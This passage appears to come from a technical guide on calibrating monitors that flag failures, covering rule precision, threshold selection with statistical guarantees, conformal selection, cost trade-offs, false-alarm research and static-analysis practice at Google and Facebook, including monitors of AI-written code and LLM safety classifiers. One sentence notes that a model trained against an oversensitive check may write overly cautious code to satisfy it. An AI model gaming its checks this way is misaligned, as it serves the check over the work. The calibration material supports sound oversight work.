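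Their figures also show that shrinkage makes little difference when checkers vary widely in precision. The precision of the nine checkers on System X ranged from 3% to 93%. A prior fitted to them has the weight of only about 1.4 flags, so a checker with 14 correct flags out of 17 drops only from 82% to 79%.

### Ranking flags instead of switching off rules

A team can also leave every rule on and sort the flags, so that engineers read the flags most likely to be real failures first and stop when too many are false positives. *Z-Ranking* (Kremenek and Engler, 2003) describes an early statistical method for sorting a tool's warnings before anyone inspects them. It uses heuristics to detect when one mistake in the analysis has caused many false positives. In one Linux file, for example, a checker that couldn't handle a particular kind of lock produced 14 false positives.

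Kremenek and colleagues saw that sorting warnings only once ignores what engineers learn as they read them. On Linux, 65% of warnings were real bugs. The figure rose to 91% if another warning in the same function had proved to be a bug, and fell to 22% if another had proved false. Their later method reorders the remaining warnings after each inspection, and did two to eight times better than random order. Only 35% of the Linux warnings shared a function with another one, so the method also uses weaker links between warnings in the same file or directory.

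The beta formula above doesn't account for this clustering, so it counts five correct flags from one function the same as five from different programs.

### What a rule adds to the others

A team that knew every rule's precision exactly could still choose the wrong rules, because different rules can flag the same output. A rule's marginal precision is the precision of the flags that only that rule raises. Suppose a monitor has three rules and there are 120 failures to find.

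| Rule | Flags | Correct | Precision | Flags no other rule raises | Correct among those | Marginal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 80% | 50 | 32 | 64% |
| B | 50 | 48 | 96% | 0 | 0 | none |
| C | 50 | 20 | 40% | 50 | 20 | 40% |

Rule B is the most precise, but A raises every flag that B does, so switching B off changes nothing while A is on. Rule C is the least precise, but it finds 20 failures that A and B miss, which raises recall from 67% to 83%. A team that enabled only rules with a precision above 90% would keep only B and catch 48 failures. If the team enabled A and C instead, it would catch 100, at a combined precision of 67%.

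Marginal precision changes whenever the team switches a rule on or off. If A were off, B would be the only rule flagging its 50 outputs. Two identical rules would each appear to add nothing, but switching off both would lose everything they catch. A team should therefore remove one rule at a time and recalculate after each removal. It also has to log every rule that fires on an output, because a monitor that stops at the first match doesn't record the overlap.

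Shapley values, from game theory, avoid the dependence on order by averaging what a rule adds over every order in which the team could switch the rules on. A's value is 56 failures caught, B's is 24 and C's is 20. B gets credit because it would add 48 catches if it came before A. Shapley values divide the credit fairly, but they don't necessarily identify the best set of rules. A team that kept the two rules with the highest values would choose A and B and catch 80 failures, 20 fewer than with A and C.

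### ARMS, a system for pruning fraud rules

Aparício, Barata and colleagues at Feedzai, a company that detects payment fraud, describe a system that automatically searches for a good set of rules (*ARMS*, 2020). Each rule accepts a payment, declines it or alerts an analyst, and when several rules fire, the one with the highest priority decides. Some rules also blacklist cards or email addresses, and other rules check that blacklist, so switching off one rule can stop another from firing.

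ARMS works on past payments, using a record of which rules fired and which payments proved fraudulent. For any set of rules, it works out what the system would have decided, including the effects on the blacklist, and scores the result by a formula that the client chooses. It can't try every combination, since 193 rules can be on or off in about 10⁵⁸ ways. It offers three ways to search:

- Random search switches off rules at random many times and keeps the best set.
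- Greedy search starts with the optional rules off and repeatedly switches on the one that helps most.
- Genetic search keeps the best sets from each round, combines them in pairs and makes small random changes.

Aparício and colleagues tested ARMS on two online merchants. At the first, they aimed to reduce the number of rules and alerts while keeping recall at 95% or more of its original level. ARMS switched off about half of the 193 rules. At the second, which had between 77 and 90 rules, they aimed mainly to raise recall without raising the false positive rate, and ARMS switched off about 80% of the rules.

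A search through thousands of rule sets is very likely to find one that looks good by luck. To guard against this, the researchers searched on one month of payments, compared the winners on the next month and tested the final choice on a third. They did this for four overlapping periods. At the merchant with fewer rules, greedy search exceeded the limit on false positives in two of the four periods, while random search did about as well as genetic search.

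Rules can also interfere with each other in ways that measuring each rule's precision separately would not show. On synthetic data, recall rose from 13% to 53% when a genetic search switched off 45 of 98 rules, probably because some of those rules had been accepting fraudulent payments that other rules would have caught.

Aparício and colleagues tested ARMS only on past payments, so nobody knows how fraudsters would have reacted to the smaller rule sets. At the merchant with 193 rules, ARMS also couldn't evaluate the rules that automatically declined payments, and left them on, because nobody had checked whether most of those declines were correct. The merchant had automatically declined about 14 times as many payments as it had confirmed as fraud. Aparício and colleagues also report that Gianini and colleagues used Shapley values to cut another fraud system from 51 rules to 30 without lowering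 its F-score.

### Choosing a threshold

Each possible threshold for a classifier is in effect a separate rule, so a threshold too can look precise by chance. The obvious method is to label a random sample of outputs and choose the lowest threshold at which, say, 90% of the sample's flags are correct. Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020) ran this method 100 times in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*. More than half the runs had a true precision below 65%, and some went as low as 20%.

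Users of their own algorithm, SUPG, specify a target precision, a number of labels and an acceptable chance of failure. SUPG calculates a lower confidence limit on precision at each candidate threshold, dividing the chance of failure among the candidates as in a Bonferroni correction. It then picks the lowest threshold whose limit is above the target.

SUPG also chooses which outputs to label by sampling in proportion to the square root of the score, with a tenth of the sampling weight spread evenly over all outputs in case the scores predict failures poorly. The first half of the labels gives an upper limit on the number of failures. If there are at most 90 failures and the precision target is 90%, a threshold that flags more than 100 outputs can't reach that target, so the algorithm uses its remaining labels on the 100 highest-scoring outputs.

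SUPG's guarantee is only approximate because it uses a version of the simple interval described earlier, which works badly for small samples and high precision. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) presents a successor, BARGAIN, whose guarantee holds for samples of any size. The paper reports that BARGAIN's recall was up to 118% higher than SUPG's at the same precision target.

### A procedure step by step

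*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a general method with an exact guarantee. Suppose a team wants a precision of at least 80% and accepts a 5% chance of choosing a threshold that falls short.

1. The team fixes the target, the 5% and the list of thresholds before it sees any labels.
2. It draws a random sample of live outputs and has experts label them. If it won't consider a threshold below 0.5, it can sample only from outputs that score at least 0.5. Here it labels 400.
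3. For each threshold, it counts the labelled outputs that score at least that much, and how many of them are acceptable. Those are the wrong flags.
4. It calculates a p-value from the binomial distribution, which is the chance of seeing so few wrong flags if 20% of all flags at that threshold were wrong.
5. It starts at the highest threshold and moves down as long as the p-value is at most 5%. At the first failure it stops, and it uses the last threshold that passed.

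| Threshold | Flags in the sample | Wrong | Precision in the sample | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 2 | 95% | 0.8% | pass |
| 0.90 | 90 | 8 | 91% | 0.4% | pass |
| 0.80 | 160 | 20 | 88% | 0.9% | pass |
| 0.70 | 240 | 36 | 85% | 2.9% | pass, chosen |
| 0.60 | 320 | 60 | 81% | 32% | fail, stop |
| 0.50 | 400 | 90 | 78% | | not tested |

The obvious method would have chosen 0.60, where precision in the sample is just above 80%. A Bonferroni correction for six thresholds would require a p-value below 0.83%, so the team would have to use 0.90 and would flag far fewer outputs.

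Testing in a fixed order needs no such correction. The procedure can choose a bad threshold only if it wrongly approves the first bad one it reaches, and the chance of that is at most 5%. But a poor starting point can end the search at once. If only ten labelled outputs scored above 0.99, the p-value there would be 11% even if all ten were failures, so the search would stop. In a test on photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds with fewer than 25 predictions.

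The 5% is a limit on how often the procedure fails. If many teams followed it, at most one in 20 would end up with a threshold whose long-run precision is below 80%. Even if long-run precision is 80%, five or six of the next 20 flags could easily be wrong.

The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- The labelled outputs are a random sample from the same population as the live outputs. This is the most important assumption and the hardest to check.
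- The outputs are independent of one another. If the team samples several turns from each conversation, the p-values will be too small.
- The labels are right. If an AI judge confirms too many flags, the procedure will choose too low a threshold.
- The developers didn't use the labelled outputs to train the classifier.

If a monitor checks each reply repeatedly, a developer has to calibrate it on whole replies, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. The monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), for example, checks a reply repeatedly while a model is writing it, and raises an alarm the first time a safety signal falls below a threshold.

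### Conformal selection

The methods above find one threshold for all future outputs. Conformal selection (Jin and Candès, 2022, *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*) instead chooses which outputs to flag within a particular batch, such as everything a coding agent produced overnight. It keeps the expected share of wrong flags below a limit.

For each new output, the method counts the labelled outputs that were acceptable but scored higher. In the simplest version, with n labelled outputs,

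p-value = (1 + acceptable labelled outputs with a higher score) / (n + 1)

It then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the batch. Suppose there are 999 labelled outputs and 1,000 new ones, and the limit on wrong flags is 20%. To flag 50 outputs, the procedure needs 50 whose p-values are at most 20% × 50/1,000 = 1%. This means that for each of the 50, at most nine acceptable labelled outputs scored higher. If about nine or ten acceptable outputs in a thousand score that high, about ten of the 50 flags, or 20%, should be wrong.

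Jin and Candès show why a general claim of 90% confidence can't replace this. They used a standard conformal method, which is right about 90% of all cases, to pick out molecules active against HIV from a collection in which 3% were active. About 80% of the molecules it picked were inactive, and even at 99% confidence, more than 35% were inactive. At the 90% level, the method's output for about nine molecules in ten was "active or inactive", which can't be wrong, so it could be right about 90% of all cases even though most of its definite answers were wrong.

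The limit applies to the average over many batches, so a single batch can be much worse. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives limits on the actual share of wrong selections that hold for every cut-off at once. The team also has to choose its limit in advance, unless it uses a variant such as the one in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026).

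Batches with no flags count as having no errors, so they can make the average error rate misleadingly low. In a chemistry experiment in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026), the average share of wrong selections was 14%, close enough to the 10% limit to be consistent with it. But 67% of the runs selected nothing. If those runs counted as zero, the runs that did select something averaged about 42% wrong selections.

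Researchers have also used these ideas to decide when to trust a language model. *ACS* (2025) describes systems that use conformal selection to release reliable outputs and send the rest to human experts. *SCOPE* (2026) lets AI judges give a verdict only when their confidence passes a threshold, which is set to keep the expected error rate among those verdicts below a target.

### When the labelled outputs don't match live outputs

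Some methods guarantee a low false positive rate instead of high precision. This needs fewer expert labels, because most live outputs are acceptable, but the base rate still limits precision. *ConformalGuard* (2026) set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, the false positive rate fell from 4% to 0.8%, and recall fell from 94% to 88%. At those rates, if one output in 1,000 were a failure, about 10% of flags would be correct. With GPT-4o, the false positive rate ended up at 0.1%, well below the target, and recall fell from 89% to 56%. ConformalGuard can't set a threshold precisely if the model gives only a few distinct scores.

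Those results come from test data that resembled the calibration data. A threshold set on one collection of ordinary chatbot conversations can miss its target on another. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of harmless requests from WildChat. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless requests from another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. If recall and the base rate stayed the same, a monitor with 50% precision on WildChat would have between 22% and 33% precision on LMSYS-Chat-1M.

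The outputs that are easiest to label often resemble those the classifier learned from, and the classifier makes fewer mistakes on them. In the chemistry experiment, when the limit on wrong selections was 10%, 30% of selections were wrong after calibrating on molecules similar to the training data, compared with the 14% after calibrating on new kinds of molecules. The comparison is noisy, and the difference was statistically significant at only one of the three limits tested.

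The remedy is to label a sample of the outputs the monitor will check. Kang, Gan and colleagues chose a threshold for 95% precision using every label in a set of clear photographs, but its precision on foggy versions of them was 77%. Their method, SUPG, met the target using only about 1,000 labels from the foggy photographs.

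## Deciding whether a rule should be enabled

Whether a rule should be enabled depends on its precision, the benefit of a correct flag, and the effort wasted on a wrong one. A rule that finds typos in code comments may be right every time and still not justify the minute it takes to read each flag. If one flag in fifty points to a bug that would destroy customer data, checking all fifty may be worthwhile.

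### Break-even precision

Trębacz and colleagues want OpenAI's code reviewer to report the findings that maximise this quantity:

chance correct × cost saved − cost of human checking − chance incorrect × cost of a false alarm

Let p be the rule's precision, B the benefit of a correct flag, V the cost of checking any flag, and C the further cost of a wrong one, such as an unnecessary change to working code. The average value of a flag is then

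pB − V − (1 − p)C = p(B + C) − (V + C)

This is zero at the break-even precision:

p = (V + C) / (B + C)

Suppose checking a flag takes $20 of an engineer's time and a false alarm costs another $80.

| Benefit of a correct flag | Break-even precision |
|---|---|
| $60 | 71% |
| $500 | 17% |
| $5,000 | 2% |
| $50,000 | 0.2% |

If a correct flag saves less than the $20 it costs to check, no precision is high enough to justify enabling the rule. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook, where even a correct flag may do more harm than good.

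B is the harm the flag prevents, which can be much less than the harm the failure would do. If a bug would cost $5,000 but later tests would catch it nine times in ten, the flag saves only $500 on average, and the break-even precision rises from 2% to 17%. If other rules flag some of the same outputs, the team should compare the break-even point with the rule's marginal precision.

It is also easier to show that a rule exceeds a low break-even point. For the $5,000 rule, three correct flags in an audit of 50 are enough, because the whole Wilson interval, from just over 2% to 16%, is above the break-even point. The $60 rule would need at least 42 correct out of 50. But a rule can exceed a low break-even point and still be useless. If 3% of all outputs were failures worth $5,000 each, checking outputs at random would also save money, so the rule would be worth having only if its lift were above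 1.

### The case for enabling only precise rules

A simpler policy is to set one minimum precision and switch off every rule below it. Google does something similar with Tricorder, limiting effective false positives to 10%. The main argument for such a policy is that people stop using noisy tools. Trębacz and colleagues expected users to bypass a noisy reviewer, so they gave up some recall to make its comments more reliable.

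Developers say they want precise tools. For *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to take a survey, and 375 responded. Of these, 90% said they would accept a tool if 5% of its results were wrong, 47% if 15% were wrong, and only 24% if 20% were wrong, which is a precision of 80%. Christakis and Bird add that the makers of Coverity, a commercial bug finder, aim for fewer than 20% wrong warnings from their stable checkers. When the Coverity team has to choose, it usually prefers raising fewer false alarms to finding more bugs.

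Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks, have the same problem on a larger scale. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in these centres; 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and two disagreed. The paper also describes the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target. A new $1.6 million detection system spotted the malware, and staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have distrusted the alarm, but they don't establish that this is why nobody acted on it.

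A rule that often raises false alarms can also make people ignore alarms from accurate rules. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) cites experiments in which researchers told operators that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The operators acted on roughly that share of alarms.

Suppose engineers check the same percentage of flags as are correct. Rule A raises ten flags a week, nine of them correct, so they check 90% of its flags and find about eight failures. The team then enables rule B, which raises 90 flags a week, nine of them correct. If the engineers can't tell which rule raised a flag, they see 18 correct flags in 100 and check only 18% of them. They now find about three failures a week, less than half as many as before, even though rule B detects nine more.

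If each flag shows which rule raised it, the engineers can keep checking 90% of A's flags and check 10% of B's, finding nine failures in total. So the damage comes from mixing the two rules' flags, and a team can avoid it without switching B off.

A fixed minimum precision is also practical, because a team can measure precision but often has to guess the benefit of a flag. Without one, a rule's author can justify almost any precision by claiming that the rule prevents enormous harm.

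### How much false alarms change behaviour

The evidence that false alarms make people stop using a tool is weaker than developers' stated preferences suggest. Only 9% of the developers in Christakis and Bird's survey had used program analysis and then stopped. Their three main reasons were that their team no longer required it (24%), they couldn't find a suitable tool (21%), and they had moved to a team or company that didn't use it (18%). Some of the unsuitable tools may have raised too many false alarms, but about half of the developers who couldn't find a suitable tool blamed their programming language. When developers had to choose, 49.3% preferred fewer false alarms and 50.7% preferred fewer missed bugs.

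The developers' biggest complaint was that tools came with the wrong checks turned on. Many of these checks enforced naming conventions or looked for spelling mistakes, and they would annoy people even if every flag were correct.

To test the effect of false alarms, Layman and Roden asked 51 people, mostly students, to play a junior security analyst and judge 50 alarms about logins from two distant cities. One group saw 25 real alarms and 25 false ones, and the other saw 7 real and 43 false. Participants didn't know how reliable the alarms were and got no feedback on their answers.

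| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were real (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Average time per alarm | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The base rate explains most of the drop in precision that Layman and Roden found, although they conclude that more false alarms make analysts less precise. The second group had fewer real alarms to escalate and more false ones to escalate by mistake, so its precision would have fallen to about 39% even if it had judged each kind of alarm as well as the first group did. Its actual precision had a median of 33% and a mean of 42%. Both groups judged about three-quarters of their alarms correctly.

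The extra time is better evidence of harm. The first group spent about 31 seconds for each real alarm it saw, and the second about 153 seconds. Most of the difference is because the second group had more false alarms to read, but it also took longer over each alarm, so V can rise as precision falls.

The experiment can't rule out a loss of vigilance. The second group escalated a lower mean percentage of real alarms (69% compared with 78%), though with so few people the difference could be due to chance. Everyone also finished within an hour, whereas real analysts may see the same false alarm for months. Layman and Roden mention an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people did get worse at spotting malicious emails, but only when 99% of the alarms were false.

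In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar data to study how air traffic controllers at work responded to 497 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late. They had often started to respond before the alert sounded, which suggests that they were following the aircraft closely enough not to depend on it. An engineer who gets a flag on 2,000 lines of AI-written code may have no such independent knowledge of the code. The study also compared only five facilities, so it could have missed a modest effect.

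According to laboratory research that Layman and Roden summarise, people who lack the information to check alarms tend to obey all of them or ignore all of them. A rule that attaches evidence, such as a failing test, to each flag may therefore keep people's attention at a lower precision than a rule that gives only a warning.

Missed failures also change behaviour. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is assuming all is well when none does. False alarms reduce compliance, and misses reduce reliance. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, pilots complied less with alerts prone to false alarms. Even so, a system with four false alarms for every miss improved their accuracy, while systems prone to misses hurt their performance.

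A software team may not discover for months that a monitor missed a bug, whereas a pilot soon finds out when a warning system misses an aircraft. The team's engineers can therefore go on trusting a monitor that rarely raises a flag. If a team enables only a few precise rules, it should tell engineers which failures those rules don't cover.

### The case for keeping imprecise rules

People already accept alarms that are usually unnecessary when the possible harm is severe. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 91% of high-altitude control centres' warnings about aircraft flying too low were nuisances. The estimate relied partly on how often controllers responded, so some of these warnings may have been correct but late.

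*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports an even more extreme case. Over 11 months, a system covering West African airspace raised 315 alerts about possible conflicts between aircraft, and experts judged 313 of them false. With the costs in the first table, a rule with this precision would break even if a correct flag were worth about $15,700, far less than a mid-air collision would cost. This assumes that controllers still respond to the two real alerts after seeing so many false ones.

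One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a customer that sells drop-leaf tables. "Drop table" is also a command that deletes data from a database, and attackers try to enter it in websites' input forms. Every sale therefore triggers the rule that detects this attack. The analyst called the rule poor but said the team couldn't turn it off.

Requiring a minimum precision also excludes rules whose precision has not been measured. In *Ruling the Unruly*, Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues (2025) studied about 290,000 intrusion-detection rules at a commercial security centre, using 390 days of data from two of its customers. Apart from about 9,000 rules that the centre used only for background information, 791 rules raised any alert. Requiring proof of precision would have forced the centre to switch off more than 99% of its rules, even though a rule that never fires takes up none of the analysts'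 time.

The centre reported 42 security incidents in that period. Only rules at most a week old detected four of them, and only rules not updated for more than two years detected another ten. One rule, last updated in 2014, looked for a pattern in the web addresses used by the Zeus malware. It raised very few alerts and caught an infection by different malware that used similar addresses. A centre that measured each new rule for a month before enabling it would have missed the four incidents that only new rules detected, and one that removed old rules because their original target had disappeared could have missed some of the other ten.

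Teuwen and colleagues also found that a small minority of rules caused most of the unnecessary work, while about 80% of the rules that fired raised less than one alert a day. A team can therefore remove much of this work by dealing with those few rules, without setting a minimum for the rest.

Attitudes to false alarms may be changing too. O'Callahan (2017), in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, recalls that when he was a graduate student, researchers assumed nobody would use a bug finder that raised many false alarms. He now sees communities of developers in some fields who accept them.

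The argument from severe harm depends on a good estimate of B, and users' priorities are a poor guide to it. Christakis and Bird examined 256 serious incidents at 17 Microsoft services and classed 65% as reliability errors. Developers in the survey ranked reliability ninth among the 13 kinds of problem they wanted tools to find. A team can get a better estimate from its own incidents, by asking how much harm each one did and whether the rule would have flagged it in time.

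The argument also assumes that reviewers will recognise a correct flag as correct. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own workplace. They judged 83% of the cases correctly but could seldom justify their decisions properly. If reviewers also recognised 83% of real failures, the break-even precision for a $5,000 benefit would rise only from 2% to 2.4%. If they recognised 10% because they had grown used to false alarms, it would rise to 17%.

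### Making a noisy rule less costly

Instead of being switched off, a noisy rule can be kept on without triggering investigations. At Teuwen and colleagues' centre, analysts look at alerts from the 9,000 background rules only when they are hunting for threats or when another alert has given them a reason to investigate.

Another option is throttling, which limits how often a rule can raise the same alert. One rule in the study looked for a label that programs written in the Go language attach to web requests by default. Some malware uses it, but so do harmless programs, and a single harmless program could set off an alert with every request. With throttling, the analyst would get one alert per computer in a given period. A match would still be a weak sign of malware, but the analyst would spend much less time on each harmless program.

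Sometimes the rule needs a better definition of failure. Another rule flagged every attempt to open the administrator page of ColdFusion, a program for building websites. Most of its false alarms came from computers that didn't run ColdFusion. Teuwen and colleagues suggest also checking the server's reply, so that the rule fires only when the server grants access.

This kind of fix suits many false alarms in security work. Alahmadi and colleagues found that most false alarms were "benign triggers", in which the rule correctly detects what it was written to detect but the organisation has a legitimate reason for the activity. The usual remedy is an exclusion, such as ignoring a known testing tool. However, *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper on collections of detection rules, reports that exclusions accumulate and persist, so each one should have an expiry date or a regular review. Otherwise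 an attacker could use an exclusion that is no longer needed.

A noisy rule can also become less valuable over time. Teuwen and colleagues recommend accepting alerts about failed attacks when the risk is high, for example just after someone discovers a new software weakness, and updating the rule once the risk has changed.

If a machine receives the flags, V may be close to zero. Trębacz and colleagues let the automated checks they use to train code-writing models be oversensitive, because catching mistakes matters more there than avoiding false alarms. Wrong flags are still harmful, since the model may learn to write overly cautious code to satisfy the check. They therefore make it a separate task to train the reviewer that people see.

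### Matching the action to precision and severity

A team can compare ways of enabling a rule by estimating B, V and C separately for each. Suppose a rule flags AI-written changes that may damage stored data, and the team estimates the following values.

| Action | Share of harm prevented | Cost of checking a flag | Further cost of a wrong flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment for the author | 50% | $5 | $5 |
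| Hold for a specialist | 90% | $30 | $20 |
| Block without review | 100% | $0 | $300 |

Authors ignore some comments, so comments prevent only half the harm. Blocking prevents all of it, but a mistaken block delays good work. If a failure would cost $1,000, the average value per flag is

- comment: 505p − 10
- hold: 920p − 50
- block: 1,300p − 300

Holding breaks even at a precision of about 5%, but a comment is worth more until precision reaches about 10%. Blocking breaks even at 23%, but holding is worth more up to 66%. A team should therefore choose the action with the highest value. If it chose the most forceful action that breaks even, it would block far too often.

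The next table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger harms. Each cell gives the range of precision in which that action has the highest value.

| Cost of a failure | Record only | Comment | Hold | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | below 18% | 18–73% | 73–86% | above 86% |
| $1,000 | below 2% | 2–10% | 10–66% | above 66% |
| $100,000 | below 0.02% | 0.02–0.1% | 0.1–2.4% | above 2.4% |

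A rule with 50% precision should produce a comment if a failure costs $100, a hold if it costs $1,000 and a block if it costs $100,000. A single minimum precision would treat all three cases alike.

The bottom row is the least certain because it assumes that specialists still catch 90% of failures when they review hundreds of good changes for every bad one. If they caught only half, holding would never be the best choice at that level of harm, and blocking would become best above about 0.6%. The thresholds also depend on the $300 cost of a wrong block, which may be reasonable for a delayed code change but would be too low if the monitor could stop an urgent repair.

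### Dividing a limited review budget

The calculations so far assume that the team can check every flag if it chooses to, but often it can't. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million alerts from one security centre over four years, or about 79,000 a day. Reading each day's alerts at 20 seconds each, about the pace in Layman and Roden's experiment, would take 55 people working eight hours.

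When time is the limit, the team should rank rules by the value they produce per minute of review:

value per minute = precision × benefit of a correct flag / minutes per flag

Suppose a team has 600 minutes a week to review flags from four rules, and the only downside of a wrong flag is the time it takes to check.

| Rule | Flags a week | Precision | Benefit of a correct flag | Minutes per flag | Value per minute |
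|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked password | 60 | 50% | $400 | 2 | $100 |
| Possible data deletion | 40 | 5% | $10,000 | 10 | $50 |
| Unsafe database query | 30 | 80% | $500 | 10 | $40 |
| Unused code | 200 | 95% | $10 | 1 | $9.50 |

Reviewing every flag would take 1,020 minutes. The team should first check all the password flags (120 minutes) and all the deletion flags (400 minutes), then spend the last 80 minutes on eight of the query flags. This plan has an expected value of $35,200 a week. If the team instead started with the most precise rule and worked down, the expected value would be $23,900. If it enabled only rules with a precision of at least 80%, the expected value would be $13,900, with 100 minutes left over.

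The ranking also shows that a minute spent on a new rule costs more than the engineers' pay of $1, because that minute would otherwise go to query flags, where it is worth $40. If the new rule takes ten minutes per flag and a correct flag saves $10,000, the rule needs a precision of at least 4% to be worth the time, compared with 0.1% if the team counted only the engineers' pay.

If a classifier's scores are well calibrated, the team can rank individual flags in the same way, using each flag's chance of being correct. A deletion flag with a 3% chance would be worth $30 a minute and rank below the query flags, while one with a 20% chance would be worth $200 a minute and rank first.

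The team should also spend some time reviewing randomly chosen flags that fall below the cut-off. Otherwise, it won't notice when a rule that wasn't worth the time becomes worth it.

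## Measured precision of static analysis rules

Google allows no effective false positives from checks that stop a program from compiling, and up to 10% from checks that post comments during code review. Such limits are useful only if a rule's precision is stable enough to measure. Results from Google, Facebook and the chip maker NXP show that precision varies with the project and with when a developer sees the flag. Experiments on AI-written code have also found that a rule can have high precision and still carry no information.

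### Google's two limits

A wrong compiler error stops an engineer's work, so *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* lists further conditions for these checks. The message must be easy to understand, the fix must be easy and if possible automatic, and the check must concern correctness, not style. Google reports these problems as errors because its developers ignored compiler warnings. During code review, an engineer is already weighing comments from other people and can reject a bad one, so checks at that stage can also cover style and bugs that take effort to fix.

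According to a footnote in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, the first author chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seems to suit developers and matches the cut-off at other companies. The limit wasn't calculated from costs.

Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, in *Tricorder*, describe how Google applied the limit in 2015. Before launching an analyser (a program that runs one or more checks), the team ran it on existing code and judged a sample of its findings by hand. After launch, the team relied on the buttons that developers clicked:

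not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks / ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks)

The team put an analyser on probation if its rate reached 10%, and the author had to show progress. If the rate went above 25%, the team could switch the analyser off immediately. By 2018, the team disabled any analyser above 10% until its author had improved it. It rarely disabled one permanently. Usually the author removed or revised a few noisy checks, and the team turned the analyser back on.

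For example, an analyser that looks for errors in the documentation of Java code began on probation, and its author brought the rate below 10%. In week 24 of 2014, a new bug in the analyser raised the rate sharply. The author traced the bug through developers' reports and click records, and released a fix in week 33.

An analyser can stay under the limit even when many of its flags are wrong. Suppose developers see 100 flags, 60 of them correct. Reviewers click "Please fix" on 30 of the correct flags, and the code's authors fix the other 30 without clicking anything. People click "Not useful" on two of the 40 wrong flags and ignore the rest. The not-useful rate is then 2 out of 32 clicks, or about 6%, although precision is 60%.

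Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and could not count how many findings developers saw. On an average day, Tricorder produced 93,000 findings, most of which never appeared in a review because they concerned lines the author hadn't changed. Developers clicked "Please fix" on 716 findings and "Not useful" on 48. Sadowski and colleagues call the clicks a good signal of "developer annoyance", and the 10% limit is probably best read as a limit on annoyance too.

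The overall not-useful rate, about 5% in late 2014, also reflects style checks more than bug finding. Of the 716 daily "Please fix" clicks, 416 went to linters, which mostly check style. Error Prone, which looks for bugs in Java, averaged 80 findings a day. Its not-useful rate was also low, but varied more from week to week because it had so few findings.

Google lets projects turn on optional analysers, some of which raise too many false alarms for general use but are valuable to particular teams. One warns when a change to a data format would make older stored data unreadable. Teams that store data in that format need this warning, but it annoys other teams. By January 2018 Google had about 70 optional analysers, and 2,500 projects had turned on at least one. Google also lets specialised teams browse the results of noisier analysers in its code search tool, where other developers don't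 see them.

The 10% limit determines what everybody sees by default, but noisier rules can still run elsewhere. Google's experience shows that developers accept a strict limit. Neither account of Tricorder compares 10% with another limit, so they don't show how many useful checks a 20% limit would have added.

### When the developer sees the flag

The same check can seem precise or imprecise depending on when people see its results. In Google's survey, developers were far more likely to call an issue a real problem if they saw it at compile time than if it was in existing code. They rated 6% of the compile-time issues critical, and none of the issues in existing code.

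Even so, few developers minded receiving fixes for existing code. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, 57% were happy to get one, 41% were neutral and 2% complained of busywork. Google sent them a finished correction to approve, which takes much less effort than investigating a warning. V in the break-even formula was small, so low precision did little harm.

Facebook, now Meta, saw a larger effect with Infer, a tool that finds crashes and memory errors. The Infer team first ran it overnight on the company's whole Android codebase and assigned 20 to 30 of the issues to the developers who seemed best placed to resolve them. The team thought that fewer than 20% of the reports were false positives, yet developers fixed almost none of the assigned issues. The team then had Infer comment on each proposed change during code review, and developers fixed over 70%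 of the issues it reported.

Facebook's developers gave two reasons for the jump. A warning about old code interrupts other work, while a warning during code review concerns code the developer is already thinking about. A warning during review is also more likely to reach the right person, because the author of an old fault may have moved to another project or left. The survivor effect may also explain part of the jump, since issues that have sat in working code for months are less likely to matter than new ones.

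A team that measures precision by fix rate should therefore compare rules only at the same point in the workflow. Even then, a rule with a lower fix rate can be more valuable. Infer's check for data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once and interfere with each other, had a fix rate of about 50%. Facebook's engineers still welcomed it because such errors are very hard to track down by other means.

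Facebook's security tool Zoncolan comments directly to the developer who wrote a change only for the most reliable categories of warning. Less certain warnings about a new change go to a security engineer on duty, and the rest go onto a list that specialists search during security reviews. This lets Facebook keep less reliable rules running without making every developer read their output.

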